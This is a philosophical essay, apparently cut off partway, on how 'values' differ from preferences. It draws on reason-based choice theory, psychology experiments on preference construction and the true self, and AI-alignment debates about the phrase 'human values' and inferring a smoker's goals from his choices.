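fast, cheap and low-emission > fast and cheap > fast and low-emission > cheap and low-emission > fast > cheap > low-emission > none of them

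We can get this ranking by giving "fast" a weight of 4, "cheap" 3 and "low-emission" 2, and adding up the weights in each set. At first she thinks only about speed and price, so the plane scores 4 and the train 3, and she prefers the plane. Then her daughter asks how much carbon dioxide the flight will emit, and emissions begin to matter to her too. The train's score rises to 5 and she now prefers the train, although her ranking of the eight sets hasn't changed.

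| What motivates her | Plane | Train | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and price | 4 | 3 | Plane |
| Speed, price and emissions | 4 | 5 | Train |
| Speed and emissions | 4 | 2 | Plane |
| Price and emissions | 0 | 5 | Train |

The third row might describe a trip her employer pays for. She cares about emissions as much as before but flies anyway, because the ticket price no longer matters to her.

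Adding up weights is only a special case. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) compare it to the way philosophers talk of weighing reasons for and against. In general, a property may help an option when combined with some properties and harm it when combined with others. For example, a traveller might like a slow train if it has beds and dislike it if it doesn't.

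The model depends on two conditions. A person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties, so if only price moves her, she doesn't care which of two equally cheap trains she takes. And when a new property starts to matter, her preference between two options that both lack it stays the same. If she begins to care about beds, this doesn't change how she ranks two coaches without any. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences meet both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation yields all of them. (The proof assumes that if two sets of properties could each be the ones that motivate her, so could the set of properties they share.)

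Some apparent changes in preference are only changes in information, but Dietrich and List argue that not all of them can be. An economist might explain the traveller's case this way, saying that her preferences were stable and her daughter gave her new information. But someone who has learned a fact doesn't usually unlearn it, whereas the traveller may forget about emissions the next time she is in a hurry and remember them the time after. Dietrich and List also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would find the wine tempting and prefer to drink it. Learning what wine is like wouldn't explain that change, because he already knows.

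The model leaves so much freedom to decide what motivates people that, by itself, it can explain almost anything. It becomes testable once someone adds a hypothesis about motivation, such as that no more than three properties ever motivate a person at once. Under that hypothesis, a person can place options on at most 2³ = 8 levels, so anyone who strictly ranks nine holidays refutes the hypothesis.

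### Which part of the model the word fits

The model contains properties, a changing set M of those that motivate, and a fixed weighing relation, and "values" could refer to any of them. One of Dietrich and List's own examples counts against choosing the weighing relation, even though it is the stable part, because an egoist and an altruist would then have the same values. In the example, two people play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Every player has the same weighing relation, which adds up whatever sums of money motivate him. A selfish player is motivated only by what he gets himself, so he scores mutual cooperation at 2 and exploiting the other player at 3. An unselfish player is motivated by what both of them get, so he scores the same outcomes at 4 and 3.

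Values also can't be just the motivating properties. If they were, a second traveller who gives "low-emission" a weight of 4 and "fast" a weight of 2 would share all the first traveller's values, even though he would take the train and she would fly on a trip paid for by an employer. In *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), Dietrich and List represent moral theories by which properties matter and how they matter, and it seems right to describe a person's values in the same way. However, the set M changes too much from moment to moment to serve as the first part. A woman who books a flight in a rush, without thinking of emissions, still values the climate. What matters to her should therefore include whatever she would allow to count if it came to mind.

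This still doesn't show that her values justify anything. Dietrich and List point out that a person's motivating reasons need not be normative reasons. A politician may support invading a country because it will make oil cheap. Cheap oil explains his preference, but hardly any theory of just war would accept it as a justification. The traveller's weighing relation could be merely a set of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others, or it could be a set of judgements that some combinations are better. Dietrich and List leave both readings open. The justifying form of the generative view needs something like judgements, because a disposition to smoke whenever nicotine is available doesn't justify smoking, even to the smoker.

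Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, points out that the model also doesn't explain what makes a property a motivating one. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model on which only the colour of the cup motivates you would predict the same choice. We could rule this out by stipulating that a motivating property is one that gives you a reason, but then the model presupposes the idea of a reason and can't explain it.

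Schwarz also notices that many ordinary reasons don't belong in the model. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you say that it is raining. But you like being dry, not the rain, which is a reason because it means that the umbrella will keep you dry. So if values are reasons, they are only the reasons at the end of the explanation, such as being dry.

### Preferences made on the spot

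Psychologists have their own reasons to think that preferences come from something else. In the classic experiment, published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would sell each one for.

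Anyone who would rather play the safer bet should ask at least as high a price for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to explain the reversals away, and found that they persisted when people played for real money.

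The usual explanation is that people choosing between bets pay most attention to the chance of winning, while people naming a price start from the amount they could win. If so, many of the students had no settled preference to report. They constructed one when the experimenter asked, and which one they constructed depended on the question. Dietrich and List's model can describe this as a change in what motivates the students.

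The experiment counts against treating a person's answers as reports of a complete ranking in her head, and it raises the question of what she uses to produce them. It doesn't show that people build their preferences out of values, since a big prize isn't a value in any interesting sense. Nor does it show that every preference is as unstable as the one between these two bets, which are worth almost the same. Nobody needs to construct a preference for $16 over $4.

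### Preferences as evidence of values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing ranks above another. Values, in their sense, are mostly "thick" evaluative concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

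Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant concept separately, then commensurates the results, combining them into an overall ranking as far as possible, and then decides. Suppose an honest man's friend has written a dreadful play and asks what he thought of it. Judged by honesty, gentle criticism is best, changing the subject is second and praise is worst. Judged by kindness, on the opening night, the order is reversed. If he gives priority to kindness that evening and to honesty a month later, when the friend can still revise the script, his preference has reversed, but he values honesty as much as ever. They don't suppose that people go through all these stages every time. The man may answer out of habit, and his values can still help explain the habit.

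A simpler proposal treats values as features of options and a utility function as the formula that adds them up, much like the traveller's weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this but object that it makes values too simple. Speed is easy to measure, but judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action makes it easier. They also deny that people can always combine their values into one ranking. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where he risks severe poverty, and moving to a rich country where he would have no political freedom. He may care deeply about both freedom and security without preferring either option or being indifferent between them.

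This case is a good argument against the identity view because it contains values without the preference that the view says they are. A person can also have a preference with no value behind it, such as the smoker's desire for the next cigarette. And different values can lead to the same preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions someone who puts a career before relationships. A record of such choices looks the same whether they came from ambition or social pressure.

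The difference between a preference and the reason for it matters when circumstances change. If we know only that a woman took the train instead of the plane, we can't tell whether she would also take a ferry that pollutes more than the plane. She wouldn't if she chose the train for the sake of the climate, but she might well if she is afraid of flying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the preferences people report as evidence of what they care about.

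Edelman and colleagues argue that all attempts to correct preferences borrow standards from outside the theory of preference. Somebody has to say what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice untrustworthy. This is less obvious when the correction is to count only the preferences a person wants to have, because she supplies those meta-preferences herself. But the woman who wanted to want bottle tops to get a million dollars supplied hers too, and we could tell that she didn't value bottle tops only by asking for her reasons.

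### Criteria of choice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from a definition that helps to tell which reasons are values. On this definition, which they credit to Charles Taylor, values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend wants it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. She uses both criteria, but only the second reflects something she cherishes.

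The definition builds on *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), which looks at what people pay attention to before they choose. A man who makes a witty remark at work has picked it over his second-best joke, but he had already made a bigger choice to go around looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about the man than the remark does.

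Some attentional policies are only means to an end. Drivers watch the road to avoid crashing, and an employee may speak precisely because his boss fires people who don't. Another person decides to be more open with her friends, and notices that the friendships grow closer and that it becomes easier to know what to say. These benefits persuade her that openness is part of a good friendship, not just a means to one. Edelman calls a policy adopted for this kind of reason constitutive, and argues that people often mean such policies when they talk about their values.

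Edelman suggests finding out which kind of policy someone has by asking whether she would be glad to have a clone or a machine take it over. Most drivers would be glad to let a reliable car watch the road. The mother wouldn't send a clone to listen to her son's account of his day, even if he couldn't tell the difference. The traveller's concern with emissions could be either kind. If she checks them only because her firm's expenses form has a box for them, she would be glad to have software fill it in.

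Klingefjord and colleagues, who used this approach to interview members of the public, define a value more exactly as a set of constitutive policies that a person often uses together in some kind of situation. Under this definition, a word that people usually treat as a single value can cover several. One honest person looks for the limits of her evidence, another for ways his listener might misunderstand him, and a third for the feeling that what she is saying is really her own. All three would list "honesty" among their values, but they might give quite different advice to the man whose friend wrote the play.

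The word "instrumental" excludes less here than it seems to. The pistachio eater who looks along the counter for something green just likes the flavour and isn't using it as a means to some distant goal. She is excluded by a further condition, that a person must regard attending to the criterion as part of living well. The resulting definition is close to Watson's early definition of values as what a person thinks makes for a good life, but it also requires her to look for those things when she chooses. Under this requirement, a reader's admiration for the Icelandic sagas isn't a value if he never opens one, since he doesn't use his judgement to choose anything. The smoker's idle wish to stop isn't yet a value either.

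The condition sometimes reintroduces meta-preferences, because it concerns a person's attitude to her own attention. Edelman says that such a policy may be part of the person one wants to be. But one can also adopt it because of what one thinks about friendship, science or bringing up children, without any view about oneself.

The definition fits love less well. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a miserable job because her children would otherwise go hungry. He says the choice expresses her values if she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, but attributes it to a tough situation rather than to her values if she was desperately looking for any job that would feed them. That is fair as a comment on the job, since Janet really wants a better choice, but a mother who takes the first job she can find so that her children can eat clearly shows that she values them. Because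 the account identifies values with ways of choosing, it does not easily cover a person who values somebody but has no time to be particular about how she provides for them.

### Preferences under another name

An identity theorist will say that this only moves preferences to a different place, because giving weight to low emissions is the same as preferring a low-emission trip to an otherwise identical one. Schwarz calls Dietrich and List's theory a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", an established method that scores options by their attributes. But Schwarz approves of the method and credits Dietrich and List with letting the relevant attributes vary.

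Dietrich and List more or less concede the point, allowing that one could describe the weighing relation as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. In the abstract of a 2014 talk, *Reason-Based Rationalization*, they call it the "fundamental preference relation", and in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) a person picks the option whose motivating properties she "most prefers".

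The weighing relation would be a strange sort of preference in some cases. Dietrich and List describe a buyer who cares about whether a car is fast, big or green, in a market where every car has exactly two of these properties. When only speed and size matter to him, he ranks speed above size. When only size and greenness matter, he ranks size first, and when only greenness and speed matter, he ranks greenness first. His weighing relation is therefore cyclic, yet he ranks the actual cars consistently in every state of mind. This example depends on an unusual market, though, and the cycle would disappear with a fuller range of cars.

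Even if the identity theorist is right that the traveller's concern for the climate is a preference, it is not the same preference as her preference for the train. The concern explains her preference for the train and can remain when that preference vanishes. The identity theorist can therefore claim at most that values are a special, underlying kind of preference. These underlying preferences are about emissions, speed and honesty, not about other preferences, so if they are values, values don't have to be meta-preferences.

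### Reasons invented afterwards

People often act first and find their reasons later. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in some trials they secretly handed over the other one instead. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

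The traveller who says she took the train for the sake of the climate may really just like looking out of the window. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify an action even when they didn't cause it, and that someone trying to learn a person's values may be looking for justifications anyway. This is true, but it makes it dangerously easy to credit people with values they don't hold. An employer who turns away black applicants and talks about team spirit has also offered a justification, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he values team spirit.

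Edelman's follow-up questions are a better safeguard. Someone with a policy of being open about her feelings can describe recent chances to be open, including some she let pass, and knows when it would be out of place, such as when a stranger asks for directions. Someone who has just made up a reason will usually have little to add. Edelman gives no figures for how well these questions work, and a fluent liar could probably answer them convincingly. A stricter test is whether the person ever acts on the reason when it means giving up something they want. If the employer cared about team spirit, he would sometimes turn down a brilliant white applicant whom nobody could stand.

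An invented reason can also become a real one. The traveller told her friends that she took the train for the climate, so she may feel obliged to look up the emissions next time, and a few years later she may do it without thinking of her friends. By then the climate is one of her values, even though she was wrong about why she took the first train.

### Where the weights come from

Dietrich and List complain that economists treat preferences as an inexplicable fact about a person, but their own model treats the weighing relation in much the same way. They leave open whether deliberation can change this relation. The model doesn't explain, for example, why the traveller gives speed twice the weight of emissions.

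This objection is no reason to reject the model. Every explanation stops somewhere, and a single weighing relation that accounts for preferences in eight states of mind explains more than eight separate rankings do. But the objection matters for an account of values, because hardly anyone thinks that speed or the climate counts for nothing, and people most often disagree about the weights.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, that people sometimes find a more comprehensive value that helps them balance two others. The honest man might come to care about giving his friends criticism they can use, and could then decide on that basis when to be frank about a play and when to wait. Bronk and Beckert (2022) are less hopeful. In *The Instability of Preferences*, they argue that many of the values attached to things people buy are incommensurable, so no trade-off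 between them is uniquely rational, and that marketing, social movements and shared stories keep shifting the trade-offs people make. If they are right, the traveller's weights may be no more stable than her preferences, and an advertising campaign could change both.

Some weights are harder to shift. The mother gives her son's walk to school far more weight than the size of the kitchen, and nothing the estate agent said would change that. Asked why, she could mention the traffic and the dark winter mornings, but those are reasons to want a short walk for any child. She could only explain why this child's walk decides where she lives by saying that he is her son.

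## How people use the word "values", and whether the dispute is only verbal

Many arguments about values rest on what sounds natural to say, for instance that it sounds odd to call pistachio one of somebody's values. Philosophers mostly rely on their own intuitions about this. Psychologists have gathered evidence more systematically, by asking people about their own values and by testing when people will say somebody else values a thing.

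### Schwartz's definition

Psychologists most often use a definition by Shalom Schwartz, who looked for what earlier definitions had in common. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* lists the five features he found: values are concepts or beliefs, they concern desirable end states or ways of behaving, they hold across situations, they guide how people choose and judge, and people rank them by importance. *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior* gives a shorter version, in which values are desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide how people choose and judge.

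Schwartz identified ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, someone who gives up a weekend to help strangers may serve both benevolence and universalism but is unlikely to gain power.

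Honesty fits this definition easily. The woman's liking for pistachio is too specific to be a value, but it could express one, since pleasure is on the list. The mother's concern for her son would come under benevolence, which covers the welfare of people one is close to, but a high benevolence score wouldn't show that she puts him ahead of everyone else. The definition doesn't mention preferences about preferences.

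In Schwartz's original survey, people rate several dozen items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In a later version, they read short descriptions of people with various goals and report how similar they are to each person. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. Someone who averages 4 and rates benevolence 6 and power 2 then scores +2 and −2, as does someone who averages 5 and rates them 7 and 3.

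Most of Schwartz's ten values can be measured without his own questions. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) used an older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach and obtained usable scores for eight of the ten, all except power and tradition.

These scores predict behaviour much better for some values than for others. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, which uses a later version of the model with 19 values, cites studies linking values to many kinds of behaviour. In one of the best known, Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and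 benevolence only slightly. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social pressure explained the weak results. For example, nearly everyone helps a friend move house, whether or not they value benevolence highly. Much of this research also relies on people's own reports of what they did. This probably makes the links look stronger, since people who think of themselves as adventurous are more likely to remember their adventures.

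The same rating of a guiding principle can also mean different things. The smoker who idly wishes he could stop might sincerely give health a 7, and so might a woman who runs every morning and has never wished to be any different. The survey therefore can't show whether the word "values" refers to what people care about or to what they wish they cared about.

### Valuing and the speaker's own morals

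Joshua Knobe and Erica Preston-Roedder (*The Ordinary Concept of Valuing*, 2009) tested whether people are more likely to say that someone values a thing when they themselves think it is good. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, 2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates, using the same stories. Each student read one of two versions.

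In one version, a man called Jim believes that he ought to advance the interests of all people equally, whatever their race. But he sometimes feels a pull the other way, and sometimes acts on it in ways that foster discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other version, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, Jim lives in a racist culture and believes that he ought to favour his own race. But he sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop feeling it.

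The students then rated how much they agreed that Jim, despite his conscious beliefs, "actually values" the thing he feels pulled towards. They also rated statements about what was pulling him. The scale ran from 1 for strong agreement to 9 for strong disagreement, so lower averages mean more agreement and 5 is the midpoint.

| Statement | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
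| Jim values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The students leaned towards saying that Jim values equality and clearly denied that he values discrimination, even though in both versions he rejects the pull he feels and wishes it would go away. If valuing something were wanting to want it, he would value neither. Smith's account, on which valuing something is believing it valuable, wrongly implies the same. An account based on caring doesn't obviously do better, because if Jim's pull towards equality shows that he cares about it, an equally strong pull towards discrimination should show that he cares about that.

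The experiment was small and used students from one campus. The average for equality is only slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint, so it doesn't show that people confidently credit Jim with the value. But the gap between the two versions is large, at 2.2 points.

Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe found a similar pattern in everyday writing. For *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, they used Google to find passages containing phrases such as "she values x" and "she thinks x is good". Two raters then judged whether each writer also thought x was good. The writer seemed to agree in 93% of the "values" passages, but in only 40% of the "thinks x is good" passages. Part of this gap may come from tact and sarcasm. "He thinks prayer is good" hints that the writer doesn't think so, because otherwise the writer could have just said that prayer is good. Even so, 93% is surprisingly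 high, since "she values x" is supposed to describe her attitude, not the writer's.

### Whether goodness is part of the concept

Knobe and Preston-Roedder concluded that a thing's moral goodness is one of the features people use to decide whether someone values it. They treated valuing as a cluster concept, for which several features count but none is necessary or sufficient. These features include believing the thing is good, being motivated to promote it, feeling guilty about failing to promote it, and having a second-order desire for it. On this account, a meta-preference is evidence of valuing, but other features can outweigh it.

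Kauppinen's *Lovers of the Good* (2006), a reply to an early draft of the study, accepts the finding but not the conclusion. People go beyond what a story tells them when they try to understand somebody in it. If a friend with good judgement admires a politician you think hopeless, you look for some belief or aim that would make this reasonable, and conclude that he is irrational only as a last resort. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the principle of charity. Kauppinen thinks that readers apply it to the man in the story, whose attitudes conflict, and resolve the conflict in favour of whatever they think good. They imagine that he has come to know people of other races and seen that they matter, as Huck did with Jim. On this view, "values" describes only a person's psychology, and readers' morals affect what they assume about it. Kauppinen adds that nobody hesitates to say that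 Hitler had terrible values, because nothing in his case suggests a conflict.

The later ratings partly count against this explanation. The students thought that Jim's beliefs did about as little to draw him towards equality as towards discrimination, so they don't seem to have credited him with better beliefs in the equality version. But they may have been thinking only of his conscious beliefs, which the story described, whereas Kauppinen's proposal concerns attitudes that Jim might not be able to put into words.

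Newman and colleagues instead think people assume that everyone has a good true self and count an attitude as valuing when it comes from that self, so they see Jim's pull towards equality as one of his values. The true-self ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap between the two versions, while the ratings of his feelings and beliefs did not. This is suggestive, but the students gave these ratings after answering the question about valuing, and may have adjusted them to fit. The researchers therefore also manipulated beliefs about the true self directly, and concluded that these beliefs affect what people say a person values.

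They found a related pattern for weakness of will. One assassin decides that it would be best to quit, then kills again for the money. Readers were fairly willing to call him weak-willed (5.73 on a scale where 9 is strong agreement). Another decides that it would be best to carry on, then finds that he can't because killing feels wrong. Readers mostly denied that he was weak-willed (2.74), although he too had abandoned his considered decision. Apparently they didn't think that decision represented him.

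### The true self

Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe had studied this idea more directly in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In one version of an experiment, a man feels strong distaste for homosexuality but concludes on reflection that it is acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that it is wrong. Liberals tended to say that only the belief in favour of homosexuality was part of the man's true self, and conservatives that only the belief against it was. If people took the true self to be a person's reflective side, they would have said this of both beliefs, and if they took it to be his urges, of neither.

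Two other experiments in the same paper, with 130 and 201 participants, were about people who change, such as a neglectful father who becomes a caring one, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from society, or from neither. They more often attributed improvements to the true self. In the larger experiment the changes were political, such as from atheist to religious or from sexist to egalitarian, and participants were more inclined to attribute a change to the true self when they approved of the new outlook.

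Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated these two experiments with 803 Americans and confirmed both results, though the sizes of the effects differed. Setting aside other measured influences, whether the change was an improvement or a deterioration explained roughly 39% of the variation in answers in the original and 20% in the replication. Whether the change matched participants' politics explained roughly 4% in the original and 35% in the replication. Lee and Feldman had also let people describe themselves as independent or "other" instead of only liberal or conservative, which may have made the political comparison sharper. They did not repeat the experiment about the man in conflict with himself, which is closest to the smoker's case.

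Like the cases of Sandra and heroin, these experiments are about the true self rather than valuing, so they bear on the meta-preference view only indirectly. But they weaken an argument for it, because much of the appeal of Frankfurt's example of the addicts comes from the feeling that the addict's wish shows who he really is. Knobe suggests that philosophers may have misread this feeling because, in ordinary life, the urges people reject in themselves are usually bad. People who side with the good desire will therefore also side with the second-order desire, except in unusual cases such as Huck's.

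Lewis's defenders can reply that the experiments show how people apply the concept, not what it is, just as people's mistakes about probability don't change what "probable" means. They can also reply that the students confused "Jim values equality" with "equality is a value", which Lewis carefully separated. Neither reply can be ruled out, but both require defenders to give up the claim that ordinary speech supports the theory, and much of its support came from ordinary speech.

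### Banning the word

If ordinary usage doesn't settle what "values" means, the rival theorists may only be using the word differently. The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James pointed out that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the friends specify which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to disagree about.

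David Chalmers turns this into a general test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word; otherwise it was about something more. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that nothing simpler can replace them, and thinks the moral "ought" may be one of these. The two sides also have to avoid substitutes such as "what he really cares about", or they will have the same argument about the new phrase.

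The table applies the test to some of the disputes about values.

| Dispute | The question without the word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the smoker with only an idle wish value not smoking? | Does he wish he had no craving, and does he feel or do anything about it? | Lewis and Scheffler can agree on every fact |
| Are the mother's values her rankings or the signals behind them? | Does her brain compute a ranking of the flats from such signals? | Worley's two posts give the same answer |
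| Can one scale measure all values? | Does the brain convert every consideration into a single quantity? | Worley and Carruthers still disagree with Walasek and Brown |
| Is the honest man's value just a strong preference? | When he puts honesty above convenience, could he be mistaken? | Armstrong and Taylor still disagree |
| Does a second-order desire show what a person values? | Should a desire prevail because the person wants it to? | Frankfurt and Watson still disagree |

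Much of the disagreement about particular verdicts is therefore verbal. The mother's case is more complicated than the smoker's, because Lewis's defenders and critics may also disagree about whether she has an unspoken wish to love her son, and whether that wish explains her love or results from it. These are questions about her mind, and banning the word "values" would not settle them.

The question between Frankfurt and Watson contains the word "should", and if they are asked to replace that too, they may have no other words for stating their disagreement. That would not show that the disagreement is only verbal, because a friend who has promised to hide the smoker's cigarettes still has to decide whether to hand them over when the smoker begs.

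Under this test, the claim that only meta-preferences are values could mean several things. It might mean that people ordinarily use the word "values" this way, which the experiments make doubtful. It might mean that a wish about one's desires deserves to prevail in a way that no other attitude does. Or it might be a proposal to use the word only for meta-preferences from now on. Such a proposal can't be false, but it would be inconvenient because it would leave us without a word for the mother's attitude to her son.

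Some arguments about a word matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. If a hospital promises to respect its patients' values, it matters to a patient whether "values" covers what he wants or only what he wants to want. The staff could rewrite the promise without the word, but they would still have to decide which of the two they were promising to respect.

### Should people stop using the word?

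The same ambiguity causes trouble in other fields. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, complain that philosophers of science have written a great deal about values but left the concept unclear, and they distinguish four concepts of value. In AI alignment, Eli Tyre has proposed dropping the word almost entirely and lists more than a dozen things it can mean, including a utility function, a person's revealed preferences, ideals that stir strong feelings, experiences a person likes for their own sake, goals that give life meaning, and the moral views someone would reach after unlimited reflection.

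Tyre's main worry is that writers switch between meanings of "values". They assume that the goals behind a man's everyday actions are the same as his ranking of possible worlds, but the world he would pick as best in a thought experiment may have almost no influence on what he does day to day. Ideologies raise a similar problem. Someone devoted to one movement might easily have joined another, just as a man who loves his wife more than anyone may admit that he would have married someone else if he had lived in another town in his twenties. Tyre thinks that whatever led a person to adopt a cause is more fundamental than the cause itself, which is a version of the generative view. But, as a familiar reply goes, the man values his wife, not the process that led him to her.

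Tyre also notices that when people at a corporate training day list their values, they write "integrity" and "compassion", not "sex" or "spite". This fits the experimental results. Ordinary speakers tend to use "values" only for things they approve of. Alignment writers would usually count all four of these as values, and this technical usage is likely to mislead outsiders.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, partly agrees with Tyre but argues the other side, on the grounds that people are bad at defining the words they use. Political scientists define "power" so broadly that the definition doesn't fit their own usage, yet they may all have the same thing in mind. A devout Christian may say that his values are whatever the Bible commands, but when he faces a hard question, he decides what he thinks and then finds a passage to support it. His values must come from somewhere else,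 even though he sincerely describes them as biblical. If people are all referring to one thing and describing it badly, replacing the word with their definitions would make matters worse.

Another participant objected that this example relies on one meaning from Tyre's list without saying so. The Christian makes general statements about following the Bible and particular judgements about issues such as immigration, and he may also cheat on his wife. The participant asked why the particular judgements should show his values any more than the statements or the cheating do. The participant also thought it reasonable to keep a vague word while investigating what it refers to. But people mostly use words to make claims, and then readers need to know which meaning they intend.

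The word "values" may also have several meanings linked by analogy. People, journeys and right-angled triangles all have legs, but we don't expect all legs to have one thing in common. One reader distinguished what someone wants to be true, what they would want to be true if they knew what it would be like, and what they believe would be good if it were true. These can all differ, as when a smoker wants another cigarette, might not want it if he vividly imagined the hospital, and already believes it would be better not to have it.

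Wentworth is right that bad definitions don't prove that a word has no single meaning. People used "gold" successfully for thousands of years before they could say what gold was. But they also used "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals. Whether "values" is more like "gold" or "jade" depends on what the examples of values have in common, and the experiments give some reason to expect a mixture. If people say that Jim values equality partly because they approve of equality, then they have more in mind than a state Jim is in, and studying him more closely won't reveal the rest.

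The argument resumed over a post called *Don't use the phrase "human values"*. One reply, *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, defends the phrase as a deliberate placeholder. On this view, newcomers to AI alignment like to argue about which values an AI system should have, a minor question compared with how anyone could reliably give it any goal at all. A vague phrase lets them fill in whatever values they want and move on to the more important question. The response was that readers won't know the vagueness is deliberate, and that "alignment target" would work as well. The defender accepted this for discussions of AI, but also wanted a word for how people's values work in general, and thought "preferences" already had too definite a mathematical meaning.

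The others in that exchange disagreed about how much clarity is possible. One proposed that "human values" means the kinds of things a human-like mind can want. That definition includes chocolate cake, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much cake matters compared with avoiding disease. Another thought "preferences" was no clearer. A man who says he wants to go to the shop wants the food he thinks is there, and will stop wanting to go when he hears the shop is closed. On this view, people need to learn more about how wants change before they can talk about them precisely. A third took "values" to include the ways a person's preferences might develop with reflection, and was told that anyone who means this should say so, for example by writing "the preferences you would have after thinking for many hours".

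Using "human values" as a placeholder is harmless in a sentence such as "nobody yet understands how human values work". It does more damage in "an AI system should promote human values", which sounds like a recommendation but can't guide anybody until "human values" is replaced with something more definite.

*People mean different things when they say “values” (object vs meta values)* describes one way people talk past each other. Some speakers use "values" only for object-level preferences. Others also include wishes about how those preferences should change, such as wanting to be persuaded by good arguments, or not wanting one's values to be fixed. This is one writer's observation and not a survey, but it is easy to recognise. It offers little support for the view that only meta-preferences are values, because the second group still counts object-level preferences as values.

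Suppose a woman keeps the Sabbath strictly, and also wants to change her mind about religion if she ever hears a good enough argument against it. Someone offers her a pill that would make her beliefs permanent. A speaker from the first group will say the pill would preserve her values, and a speaker from the second will say it would destroy one of them. They agree about what the pill does and about everything she wants, so their disagreement is largely verbal. To decide whether to take the pill, she still needs to know how much staying open to argument matters to her compared with keeping her faith.

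## What each definition implies for modelling a person's goals

Suppose a man smokes on nine days in ten but wishes he didn't want to, and he lets an AI assistant do his shopping. Whether it should order cigarettes depends on what he wants, and the assistant's designers would record something different about him under each account of values.

### One smoker in four models

The commonest approach is to infer his goals from his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the usual assumption, noisy rationality. People tend to choose the option with the higher utility, but they sometimes slip, and they slip less often when the difference is large. If d is the utility of smoking minus the utility of abstaining, then on any given day

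P(he smokes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Setting the probability of smoking to 0.9 gives exp(d) = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so d = ln 9, or about 2.2. Because the gap favours smoking, an assistant built on this model would keep supplying him with cigarettes. It would treat the tenth day as a slip, though that may be the only day he did what he meant to do. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, repeated mistakes distort the inference. If his addiction gets worse and he smokes on 99 days in 100, d rises to ln 99, about 4.6, as if he had come to like smoking twice as much.

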